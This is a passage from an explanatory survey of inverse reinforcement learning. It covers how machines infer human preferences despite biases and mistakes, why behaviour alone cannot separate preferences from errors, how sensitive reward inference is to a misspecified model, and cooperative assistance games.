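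The model also allows for false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. It calculates how probable the observed walk would be under every combination of the person's tastes, her beliefs, how strongly she discounts, how noisy her choices are, and whether she is naive, is sophisticated or does not discount at all. All combinations in the permitted range start out equally likely.

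If Alice knows which restaurants are open and the two doughnut branches are identical, then under the model either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café slightly better than doughnuts, since she set out for the café but gave in to the doughnuts. If the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know it, another possible explanation for her walk is that she was going there for noodles.

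In a further test, Evans and colleagues gave their model three walks by the same person. She ate doughnuts on two of them and went to the café on the other, by Beth's roundabout route. A model that assumes her preferences are consistent over time infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 59%, not much above even, that she prefers the café, although she ate doughnuts more often.

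### The comparison with human judges

Alice and Beth are fictional, so nobody could check these answers against the truth. Evans and colleagues instead asked people to interpret the same walks, assuming that people are good at reading each other's preferences in familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew the character had accurate information, and they had seen two earlier walks that suggested she liked the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation got the highest rating for Alice, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth.

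In the second experiment, 31 people saw Alice's walk and 40 saw Beth's. They wrote their own explanations of the routes without the background information, and mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. One person thought Alice did not know about the closer doughnut shop. The model also ranked temptation below the other two explanations, because a naive or sophisticated planner takes these routes only if her tastes fall within a narrow range.

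In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59%, but the similarity is weak evidence that the model matches human judgement. Their margin of error for the human figure is 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. The human figure is also the share of people who gave an answer, while the model's figure is the probability it assigned to that answer.

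The first two experiments are better evidence, because they show that people explain odd behaviour by the same kinds of error that the model contains. But agreement with human judges does not show that the inferred preferences are right, since the judges may share a mistaken theory of why people eat doughnuts. Evans and colleagues named finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

### Wrong beliefs about how the world works

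The model above could handle mistakes about facts, such as whether a shop is open. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) covers people who misunderstand what their own actions do. For example, a driver who skids on ice may have steered sensibly for the road she thought she was on.

One method has two stages. The system first watches a person perform tasks whose goals it already knows, and searches for beliefs under which her actions would have been nearly optimal. It then uses those beliefs to interpret her actions when it does not know her goal. The first stage needs more than one task, because with only one the system can explain anything she does by supposing that she expects every action to take her straight to the goal.

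The researchers recovered rewards only from simulated users. One simulated user moved around a 49-square grid with mistaken beliefs about the controls, so it might press "left" and go down. A standard IRL method that assumed the user understood the controls failed to recover the user's reward. The same method succeeded when given the beliefs inferred in the first stage.

In a different test, twelve real people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, and the system found that their play would have suited a slower version of the game. From then on, when a player pressed a key, the system estimated where she expected the craft to go and fired whichever thruster would take it there. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions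 were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

Everyone's goal in the game was known, so this test inferred the players' apparent beliefs about the game, not their preferences. These may not be what the players actually believed. A player may know how fast the game runs but be unable to think that quickly, and Reddy and colleagues allow that people might plan with a simplified picture of a system they understand. The assistance works in either case. The system learned how the players went wrong and used this to land the craft for them, without learning to crash as they often did.

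### Learning a bias or assuming one

In the approaches described so far, the researcher must decide in advance which errors to look for. Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn the errors from data instead. They replaced the choice model with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Once the network has learned to plan as a particular person does, mistakes included, the system can search for the rewards that best explain that person's behaviour.

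Some assumption has to remain, because without one even unlimited data would leave the person's rewards undetermined. Shah and colleagues tried two. In one, they gave the system the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations, and it learned the bias from those. In the other, they gave it none of the rewards, but the network started out as a rational planner and training then adjusted it.

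The demonstrators were all simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids. There were twelve types: a perfect planner, five biased planners, and a version of each with Boltzmann noise added. The score is the share of the available reward that a machine would collect if it planned perfectly for the rewards it had inferred.

| Demonstrator | Exact planner that assumes near-perfect choices | Neural planner that assumes Boltzmann noise | Neural planner that learns the bias from known rewards |
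|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 98% | 74% | 87% |
| Naive hyperbolic discounter | 96% | 74% | 91% |
| Overconfident | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| Naive, with noise | 48% | 77% | 99% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 9% | 84% | 79% |
| Average of all twelve | 72% | 80% | 90% |

Among the neural planners, learning the bias did better on average than assuming Boltzmann noise. But the network planned less well than an exact planner, scoring 11 points lower with a perfect demonstrator. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their figures support that conclusion for demonstrators without noise, but when the demonstrators were noisy, the exact planner often failed badly and the learned one did not.

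The high scores in the first column are also partly due to the task. A biased demonstrator who still reaches the best square shows the learner where that square is, which is nearly all the information the learner needs.

The version without known rewards averaged 86%, but the average fell to about 3% when Shah and colleagues removed its initial assumption that people are fairly close to rational. The system could learn how people depart from rationality only if it started from that assumption. The version with known rewards avoids the assumption, but it needs thousands of records of real people whose true rewards are known, and nobody has those.

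*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) applies the Boltzmann idea to whole policies instead of single actions or routes, so that better policies are more probable. A policy covers a person's choices over time, so earlier choices help predict later ones. Suppose the commuter has only two possible policies, always taking the umbrella and always leaving it, with probabilities of 85% and 15%. If she leaves it on the first morning, the learner predicts that she will leave it on the second as well. The ordinary Boltzmann model would still give a 15% chance of her leaving it, even after a month of mornings without the umbrella.

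Laidlaw and Dragan's model learns a person's habits while observing her, so nobody has to list the possible biases in advance. They found that it predicted human behaviour, and supported cooperation between people and AI, as well as imitation learning did, while using far less data. The model learns how a person pursues a goal, but it does not infer the goal itself.

### Why an irrational person can reveal more

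Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, provided that the learner has the right model of the person's irrationality.

The umbrella example shows why. If the commuter never makes mistakes, she takes the umbrella every grey morning, and a learner can infer only that the penalty for a soaking is more than 3.7 points, which could mean 4 or 4,000. If she follows the Boltzmann formula with β at 1, she takes it on 85% of mornings, and a learner that knows β can work out that the penalty is 10. The learner can tell how much she cares about staying dry from how often she makes mistakes, because she would make fewer if she cared more.

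Chan and colleagues tested the idea systematically using the Bellman equation, the standard rule for planning, in which the value of a state is the highest available total of the immediate reward and the discounted value of what comes next. They changed one part of it at a time to create eight kinds of irrational planner. Some chose noisily, some misjudged probabilities out of optimism or an illusion of control, some weighed losses more heavily than gains, and some looked only a few steps ahead. In 20 small random environments, every kind except the one that distorted gains and losses could be more informative than a rational planner, if the bias had the right strength.

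They repeated the test with a simulated driver who had one of four reward functions, which differed in things like how much she valued speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between two other cars whatever her reward function. The learner gave the true reward function a typical probability of 25%, no better than guessing. When she planned only three steps ahead, a strong taste for speed made her swerve off the road to overtake, and that probability rose to 50%.

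All of this behaviour was simulated, and the benefit depends on knowing the bias precisely, though a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Assuming Boltzmann noise could be worse than learning nothing. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which might work for driving in a simulator.

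Laidlaw and Russell (2021) proved in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that a rational person can be just as revealing if she faces uncertain decisions. They studied choices between two options where one is correct but the person may not know which. For example, an emergency doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the loss from treating someone who doesn't need it is c, and the loss from failing to treat someone who does is 1 − c, the best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c.

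If an observer sees the doctor treat patients with a 12% chance of a heart attack and send home those with an 8% chance, she knows that c lies between 0.08 and 0.12. If every diagnosis were certain, all competent doctors would act alike and c could be anything between 0 and 1. The number of decisions the observer needs is roughly proportional to 1/(pε), where ε is the acceptable error in c and p measures how common cases near the threshold are. The commuter's choices are similarly informative when the forecast changes from day to day. If she starts taking the umbrella when the chance of rain reaches 11%, the observer can infer that a soaking costs her 10 points, even if she never makes a mistake.

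Laidlaw and Russell extended the proof to some imperfect decision makers. If a doctor ignores certain test results but otherwise decides as well as possible, an observer who knows which results she ignores can still recover c exactly. Under further conditions, the observer can do so without knowing which results she ignores.

### Limited attention, variable foresight and people who are still learning

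Recent work has moved from the classic biases of behavioural economics towards the limits of human thinking. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who cannot attend to everything on the road and so plans as if only some of the objects around her existed. She tends to choose a set that lets her plan well while attending to few objects, but habit also affects the choice, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to overlook ice.

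The researchers simulated 1,000 such drivers on a simple grid and tried to recover their habits of attention from 125 drives each. They could tell fairly well how inclined a driver was to notice ice or traffic cones. They had less success with parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that nearly every driver paid attention to them, whatever her habits. In a more realistic simulator, with ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover a simulated driver's habits.

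They also ran standard IRL on the drives of someone who tended to overlook ice. IRL assumed she had seen it, and could account for her route only by adding a reward for driving on ice, more random error or a different discount factor. Even the best fit was poor. The driver had crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted model mostly crossed the first and sometimes failed to reach the destination. A more flexible reward function might have matched the drives better, but would have been an even stranger account of what she wanted. Banerjee and colleagues assumed the true rewards were known when they inferred attention, so they have not yet shown that a learner can infer both together. They also have not yet shown that the method works on real drivers.

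Standard IRL assumes that people always look equally far ahead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that fits one reward function and several planners that look different distances ahead, then learns which planners to rely on in each situation. The data came from two tasks. In one, 52 people steered a pedestrian across a busy road on a screen, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a simulated motorway.

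| How often the model's top choice matched the person's action | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 55% | 63% |
| Mix of planners fixed for each attempt | 62% | 68% |
| Mix of planners that changes with the situation | 65% | 72% |
| Imitation learning | 69% | 79% |

In the road-crossing task, a single planner with limited foresight matched 61% of people's actions and accounted for most of the improvement. Mixing several planners in fixed proportions added less than 1 percentage point, and letting the mix change from moment to moment added another 3. Imitation learning still predicted people's actions best.

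The inferred rewards changed less than the predictions did. The new method's rewards had a correlation with those from standard IRL of about 0.75 for crossing the road and 0.86 for overtaking. In both methods, the rewards favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten kinds of road situation compared, although people more often stood still in six of them. These rewards plausibly describe a pedestrian who wants to cross and is waiting for a gap. But nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so the new method's better predictions do not prove that it inferred those rewards more accurately.

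Every method above treats the person's way of choosing as fixed while the machine watches. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a new subscriber to a film service who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

The proofs cover two kinds of learner. One is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer who assumes that the learner's favourite option is whatever she chose last will do almost as well as she does. But the observer can't in general learn anything more about her preferences. For example, a learner who watches only thrillers may hate comedies or like them just as much.

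The other kind chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of her own tastes that become accurate over time. The observer only has to count her choices. If the subscriber picks thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, and β is 1, thrillers are worth 1 point more to her. Her early experiments distort the count, but their effect fades as she watches more films. The observer's average error also shrinks towards zero, as long as she keeps choosing every genre often enough to count. For this to work, the observer has to know β, and the subscriber has to keep choosing comedies 27% of the time even after she knows exactly how much less she enjoys them.

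## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Every method described so far assumes something about how people choose. Even if an observer knows exactly how the commuter chooses, several reward functions may fit her behaviour equally well. Without that knowledge, the problem is much harder, because almost any preferences could produce her behaviour when combined with the right pattern of mistakes. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that researchers can ever fully eliminate the ambiguity, or the errors in their choice models, except possibly in very narrow domains.

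### Ambiguity with a known choice model

Some of the ambiguity is trivial. Doubling all of the commuter's rewards, for example, does not change which policy is best for her. A less obvious change is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ from R to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

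In effect, she gains γΦ when she enters a state and loses Φ when she leaves it one step later. Discounting reduces the later loss to γΦ, so the two cancel out.

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the potential is −10 for being outdoors without an umbrella and 0 for every other state.

| | Original rewards | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the umbrella | −1 | −1 |
| Leaving it at home | 0 | −9 |
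| Getting soaked on the walk home | −10 | 0 |
| Walking home dry without it | 0 | +10 |
| Total value of leaving it, with a 30% chance of rain | −2.7 | −2.7 |

The original rewards describe someone who hates getting wet. The shaped rewards describe someone who doesn't mind the rain, but hates going out without an umbrella and is delighted when she gets away with it. These two people would behave identically whatever the chance of rain, and whether they choose perfectly or by the Boltzmann formula. The ambiguity is therefore harmless if a machine plans with γ at 0.9, because either reward function leads to the same choices. If the machine plans with γ at 0.3, leaving the umbrella is worth −0.9 under the original rewards and −6.9 under the shaped ones, so it would leave the umbrella under the original rewards and take it under the shaped ones.

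Another change, called *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between an action's possible results while keeping the average the same. A loss of 3 points on every walk home without an umbrella, wet or dry, has the same average as a 30% chance of losing 10. But in a town where only 5% of grey days are wet, the commuter would leave her umbrella at home, while a machine that had learned the flat loss of 3 would still carry one.

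Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, if a person follows the Boltzmann formula and the observer knows β, γ and the environment, these two changes are the only ones that leave her behaviour the same. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by these two changes and multiplication by a positive number. So a learner with the correct Boltzmann model and enough data will rank every policy correctly in the environment where it observed the person, but its ranking may be wrong if the environment or the discount factor changes. Observing her in several environments helps, since her behaviour in the drier town would rule out the flat loss of 3.

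This reassuring result also requires the person to discount at a constant rate. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied people who don't, including hyperbolic discounters. In their example, buying a gym membership is worth −1 to someone, exercising is worth −16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. With k = 1, she divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. Before she buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she would like to buy it and exercise. Once she has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

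Someone else might enjoy buying memberships (+1), mildly dislike exercise (−1) and get no benefit from it. For her, too, buying is worth 1 at the desk and exercising is worth −1 afterwards. If both women are naive planners who follow the Boltzmann formula with the same β, they will buy memberships equally often and skip the gym equally often. But at the desk, only the first wants to exercise. Even given exactly how they discount, a machine couldn't infer from their behaviour which of them would appreciate some encouragement. Skalse and Abate proved that with any form of discounting other than the constant kind, behaviour does not contain enough information to identify the policy that is best for the person.

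### One policy, three explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows the environment and a person's whole policy. The observer can therefore predict everything she will do, but does not know how she turns her preferences into choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns reward functions into policies. Her policy is π = p(R). The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. The observer has to infer both p and R from π.

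Suppose the commuter takes her umbrella on every grey morning. Here are three explanations:

| | What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser of R | To stay dry | Always picks the best option | Handing her the umbrella |
| Perfect minimiser of −R | To get soaked | Always picks the worst option | Hiding the umbrella |
| Fixed habit | Nothing | Follows a fixed list of what to do in each situation | Nothing |

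Observing her in other environments does not help. In the drier town, the maximiser and the minimiser both leave the umbrella at home, because minimising −R is the same calculation as maximising R. The list of habits covers every situation, so it also includes leaving the umbrella at home in that town.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

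Because of this, a machine that tries to help could do very badly. The *regret* of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which says that for every policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. For example, in a single choice between two options whose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A machine that knows nothing about the rewards can limit its expected regret to 1 by tossing a coin, but it can't guarantee less.

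### Why simplicity does not help

Results like this, known as *no-free-lunch theorems*, are common in learning theory, and researchers usually get around them by preferring simple explanations. Endless strange hypotheses fit any finite set of observations, but most are complicated. It seems natural to hope that "she wants to stay dry" is simpler than the other explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, which is its *Kolmogorov complexity*. Their argument has four steps:

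1. Any explanation that fits the policy can be turned into a program for the policy by adding one instruction, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A program for the policy can be turned into the fixed-habit explanation by adding another short instruction, which is to ignore the reward function and follow this policy. So the fixed habit is about as simple as an explanation can be.
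3. The same is true of a reward function that gives the person 1 point for doing whatever she does and 0 for anything else, together with a planner that maximises immediate reward.
4. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner reverse it back gives an explanation with opposite preferences. So every explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple.

They also conjecture that an explanation most people would find reasonable is much more complex than the policy, because it has to specify exactly which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include many such details. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American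 and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in another changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument. If what counts as a mistake depends partly on who is judging, the policy alone is not enough to identify mistakes.

The argument assumes that the programming language can express operations like "reverse the sign" briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation of the commuter is the single digit 0, and no agreed definition of a reasonable language would exclude it. But the inventor would need to know what the commuter wants before designing that language.

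Two explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. Under the standard way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation that is 10 bits shorter than another is about 1,000 times as probable. The theorem limits the difference in length between an explanation and its opposite, but doesn't determine which is shorter. In the commuter's case, neither has an obvious advantage, because a program that maximises the total and scores a soaking as −10 is about as long as one that minimises the total and scores a soaking as 10.

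The least secure part of the argument is the conjecture that a reasonable explanation of a person's behaviour is more complex than one that treats it as a fixed habit. The shortest program that reproduces her behaviour may already have one component that stores her values and another that plans, in which case a reasonable explanation might need only a few extra bits. It would still be only about as simple as the fixed habit, because no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. Simplicity alone therefore won't single out a person's preferences, even if the conjecture is false. If the conjecture is true, the problem is worse, because a learner biased towards simplicity will favour the wrong answer.

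Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count a program's running time as well as its length. These don't help, because following a fixed habit takes no longer than following the policy.

### What could settle the question

People judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that preferences are unknowable. People must share assumptions that they did not learn purely from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. The Boltzmann formula makes one by requiring β to be positive, which rules out the commuter who wants to get soaked and always fails. Shah and colleagues' system for learning biases without known rewards needed a similar assumption to work.

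Another option is to ask the commuter what she wants, but her answer is also behaviour, and her policy already includes it. If she is a perfect minimiser who wants to get soaked, "I hate getting wet" is another badly chosen action. To learn from her answer, the observer has to assume that people's statements about their wishes are usually sincere and roughly accurate. That assumption is reasonable, but it is still normative. It also has limits, since people's answers about their values can change with the order of the questions, and people tend to overlook their own biases.

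An observer could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a full house, who will win unless her opponent has four tens. He probably doesn't, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning is different. If the player were a computer program, an observer could check whether it calculates its chance of winning from the cards or from the opponent's behaviour, and whether it calls when that chance is high or low.

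This would work only if the observer knew what the program's variables stood for. A variable called "chance of winning" might represent something else, and nothing in a brain is labelled. Neuroscientists might supply the labels, but somebody would still have to decide which brain processes count as wanting something and which count as making a mistake.

A more radical reply is that a machine may not need to separate preferences from mistakes, because predicting what people do is enough. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains what this would give up, and poses what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*. Given unlimited computing power and a complete table of how a person would act after anything she might observe, the task is to work out, at least roughly, what she wants and express it in any sensible form. He considers even this version far from solved.

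He argues that predicting a person's behaviour perfectly only lets a machine imitate her perfectly. To do better than she does, the machine needs a model of her mistakes to determine which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard. In his words, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Ordinary machine learning can't supply that model because it rewards accurate predictions, and a prediction can be accurate without separating good decisions from bad ones.

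Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. Progress in cognitive science might show how to separate preferences from mistakes, but he thinks it more likely to show that the question was badly posed. If he is right, people have no single set of preferences underneath their mistakes, and the machine's designers would have to choose how to interpret people's behaviour.

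### Accurate predictions from wrong preferences

Steinhardt and Evans make a more practical version of this point. They say a learner can easily be wrong about what a person is able to do, what she knows, and what she is planning.

If a learner thinks the commuter's umbrella is at home when she has left it at work, it will infer that she doesn't mind the rain. Someone who keeps forgetting a password may appear to enjoy resetting it. Even deciding what counts as an action can be difficult. When a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, it is debatable whether this reveals anything about the pilot's values.

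Steinhardt and Evans also simulated someone with nine days to finish a tedious task. She loses 1 point by working on it, and she puts it off until the last day. One learner assumes she is rational apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less than 1 point to her, because a rational person would either do the task on the first day or never do it. When she finally does it, the learner's estimate returns to roughly where it began. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

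Long-term plans are particularly hard to recognise. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes her real goal could reach 100%, but small errors elsewhere in it might push its accuracy below 99%, and the wrong explanation would then score higher.

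One objection is that people who study for an exam behave differently from people who study for fun, so a learner that inferred the right goal should predict the details of their behaviour better. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but not conclusive. They point out that early language models treating text as a plain sequence of words predicted it better than models built on linguists' theories of sentence structure. A model can be closer to the truth about what produces the data and still predict the data less well.

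### The cost of a slightly wrong choice model

Psychologists can keep improving models of human choice, but those models will never be perfect, so it matters whether preferences inferred with a nearly correct model will be nearly correct too.

In a 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors each standard choice model tolerates under two tests. The first requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one. The second is stricter and requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

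| Assumed choice model | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| The person never makes mistakes | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The condition for Boltzmann rationality is fairly easy to meet. Random slips usually satisfy it, but systematic errors often don't. A commuter who forgets her umbrella one grey morning in five, however much is at stake, does not follow the formula, but a learner that uses the formula will still find her best policy in the town where it observed her. The person who intends to eat at the café but ends up with a doughnut on 73% of evenings does not meet the condition, at least if the café really is better for them.

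None of the three models tolerates an error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of moving between states. In 2022 Skalse and Abate assumed that small errors of this kind would presumably have small effects. Their next paper showed that this isn't always true. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. Two reward functions that rank all policies in the same order are at distance 0, two that rank them in opposite orders are at distance 1, and unrelated ones are at about 0.5. They proved that:

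- If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, a learner cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, provided that actions make some difference to what happens next.
- The same limit applies if the assumed probabilities of moving between states are wrong by any amount.
- If a person's behaviour differs even slightly from the assumed model, a learner cannot guarantee any error below 1. This applies to every choice model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, including Boltzmann rationality.

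Potential shaping explains the result about discounting. Suppose the commuter's discount factor is 0.9 and the machine assumes 0.89. A stranger has the same rewards as the commuter, except that she gains 180 points when she leaves her umbrella at home and loses an extra 200 on the walk back. At 0.9 these amounts cancel out, so the two women behave identically and the machine must learn the same reward function from both. At 0.89 they don't quite cancel. Leaving the umbrella is worth −2.67 under the commuter's rewards and −0.67 under the stranger's, while taking it is worth −1 under both. The machine should therefore take the umbrella for the commuter and leave it for the stranger, but a single reward function will lead it to the wrong choice for at least one of them.

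Nobody is likely to have the stranger's preferences. Skalse and Abate's definition covers the worst case, so a choice model fails if even one such pair of reward functions exists. They acknowledge this and suggest that a learner might regain some guarantees by considering only plausible reward functions. It is difficult to exclude the strange ones without also excluding the true one.

The result about slightly different behaviour is also less worrying than it seems. Someone who takes her umbrella on 50.1% of mornings behaves almost exactly like someone who takes it on 49.9%, though their preferences are opposite. The distance measure counts mistaking one preference for the other as a total error, but the mistake would do very little harm to someone so close to indifferent.

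### A worst case and a reassuring bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied the same question and were more optimistic, although they also found a bad worst case. They proved that for any task with continuous actions, such as steering, and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who differs from the assumed choice model by as little as you like in every situation, and whose most likely actions are exactly those demonstrated. The squared error in the rewards inferred for this person is still more than half the maximum possible. To construct this person, they changed her behaviour only at the exact actions the learner saw, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

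Their reassuring result is an upper limit on the average squared error:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ* are the true reward parameters and θ̃ are the inferred ones. D measures how much the probability distribution of the person's actions differs from the one the model predicts given her true rewards. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over the situations she encounters. Halving D halves the limit, so a more accurate choice model gives a stronger guarantee.

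The result needs two assumptions. The data must single out one set of reward parameters, which excludes the ambiguity described earlier. The person's behaviour and the model must also be *strongly log-concave*, meaning that as the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least a fixed amount, c. Roughly, once a rising reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes her more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which this assumption fails, and warn that anyone relying on the limit in such cases could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

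The limit can also be too loose to be useful. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues show that D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where γ* is the person's discount factor and γ̃ is the one the model assumes. With two actions, rewards of up to 10 points and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, this comes to about 36. But if the model gives each of the two actions at least a 1% chance, D can never be more than 4.6, so here the formula guarantees nothing. It does show that the error has to shrink eventually as the model improves.

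The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In grid mazes and the Lunar Lander game, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident about their control or still learning. Small errors in the choice model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then collected games from ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, and trained a program to imitate them. As they gradually changed the assumed choice model from a near-perfect player to this imitation, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate.

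In all of these tests, however, the learner had to infer only one number, such as the value of reaching the goal or the position of the landing pad. That leaves little room for potential shaping or for strange preferences like those of the woman who loves leaving her umbrella at home. Much of the disagreement between the Oxford and Berkeley researchers arises because Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, while Hong and colleagues assume that the learner already knows its general form. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the squared distance between reward functions, since two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

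Larger errors in the choice model clearly do harm even in simple tests. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality damaged the inference far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one maze, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because she couldn't see a larger one further away, and the learner inferred that she valued the two about equally.

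Skalse and Abate recommend using IRL cautiously, inspecting the reward functions it produces and combining it with other sources of information. They also suggest designing machines that allow for the possibility that their learned reward function is wrong.

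## Machines that are uncertain about what people want

A machine can allow for errors in its learned reward function by acting while it is still learning, so that it can ask, wait or leave a decision to the person. Standard IRL does not allow this, because the inference ends before the machine acts. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed treating the whole process as a game that a person and a robot play together. Researchers now usually call this an *assistance game*.

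### The assistance game

The game has two players, and its rules are short:

- At every step, both players see the state of the world and choose an action, and each sees what the other did.
- A set of numbers, θ, determines the reward function. The person knows θ and the robot does not.
- Both players know how probable each value of θ was at the start.
- After every step, both receive the same reward, which is the person's.

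The robot and its owner share a reward, so when the robot learns that she likes coffee, it has a reason to make her some, not to get coffee for itself.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Such pairs are usually very hard to find when players have private information, because each player has to allow for everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the problem into one for a single imagined coordinator, who sees whatever both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "if you prefer tea, do this, and if you prefer coffee, do that".

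The coordinator faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. The POMDP has 2,000 states if there are 100 states of the world and 20 possible reward functions. The robot does not need to remember the game's whole history, because its current probabilities for θ contain everything relevant.

The coordinator still has a huge number of rules to choose from. If the person has five actions, there are 5²⁰ possible rules for 20 reward functions, or about 95 trillion. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person knows everything. Their method also works for people who are not perfectly rational. But nobody can program a person to follow a coordinator's rules, so the solution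 describes the best the two could do with perfect coordination.

### Why a person should teach

Most IRL methods assume the person acts as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting this way can teach the robot poorly, even if the robot expects it. In their example, a woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. She makes two items in any combination while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

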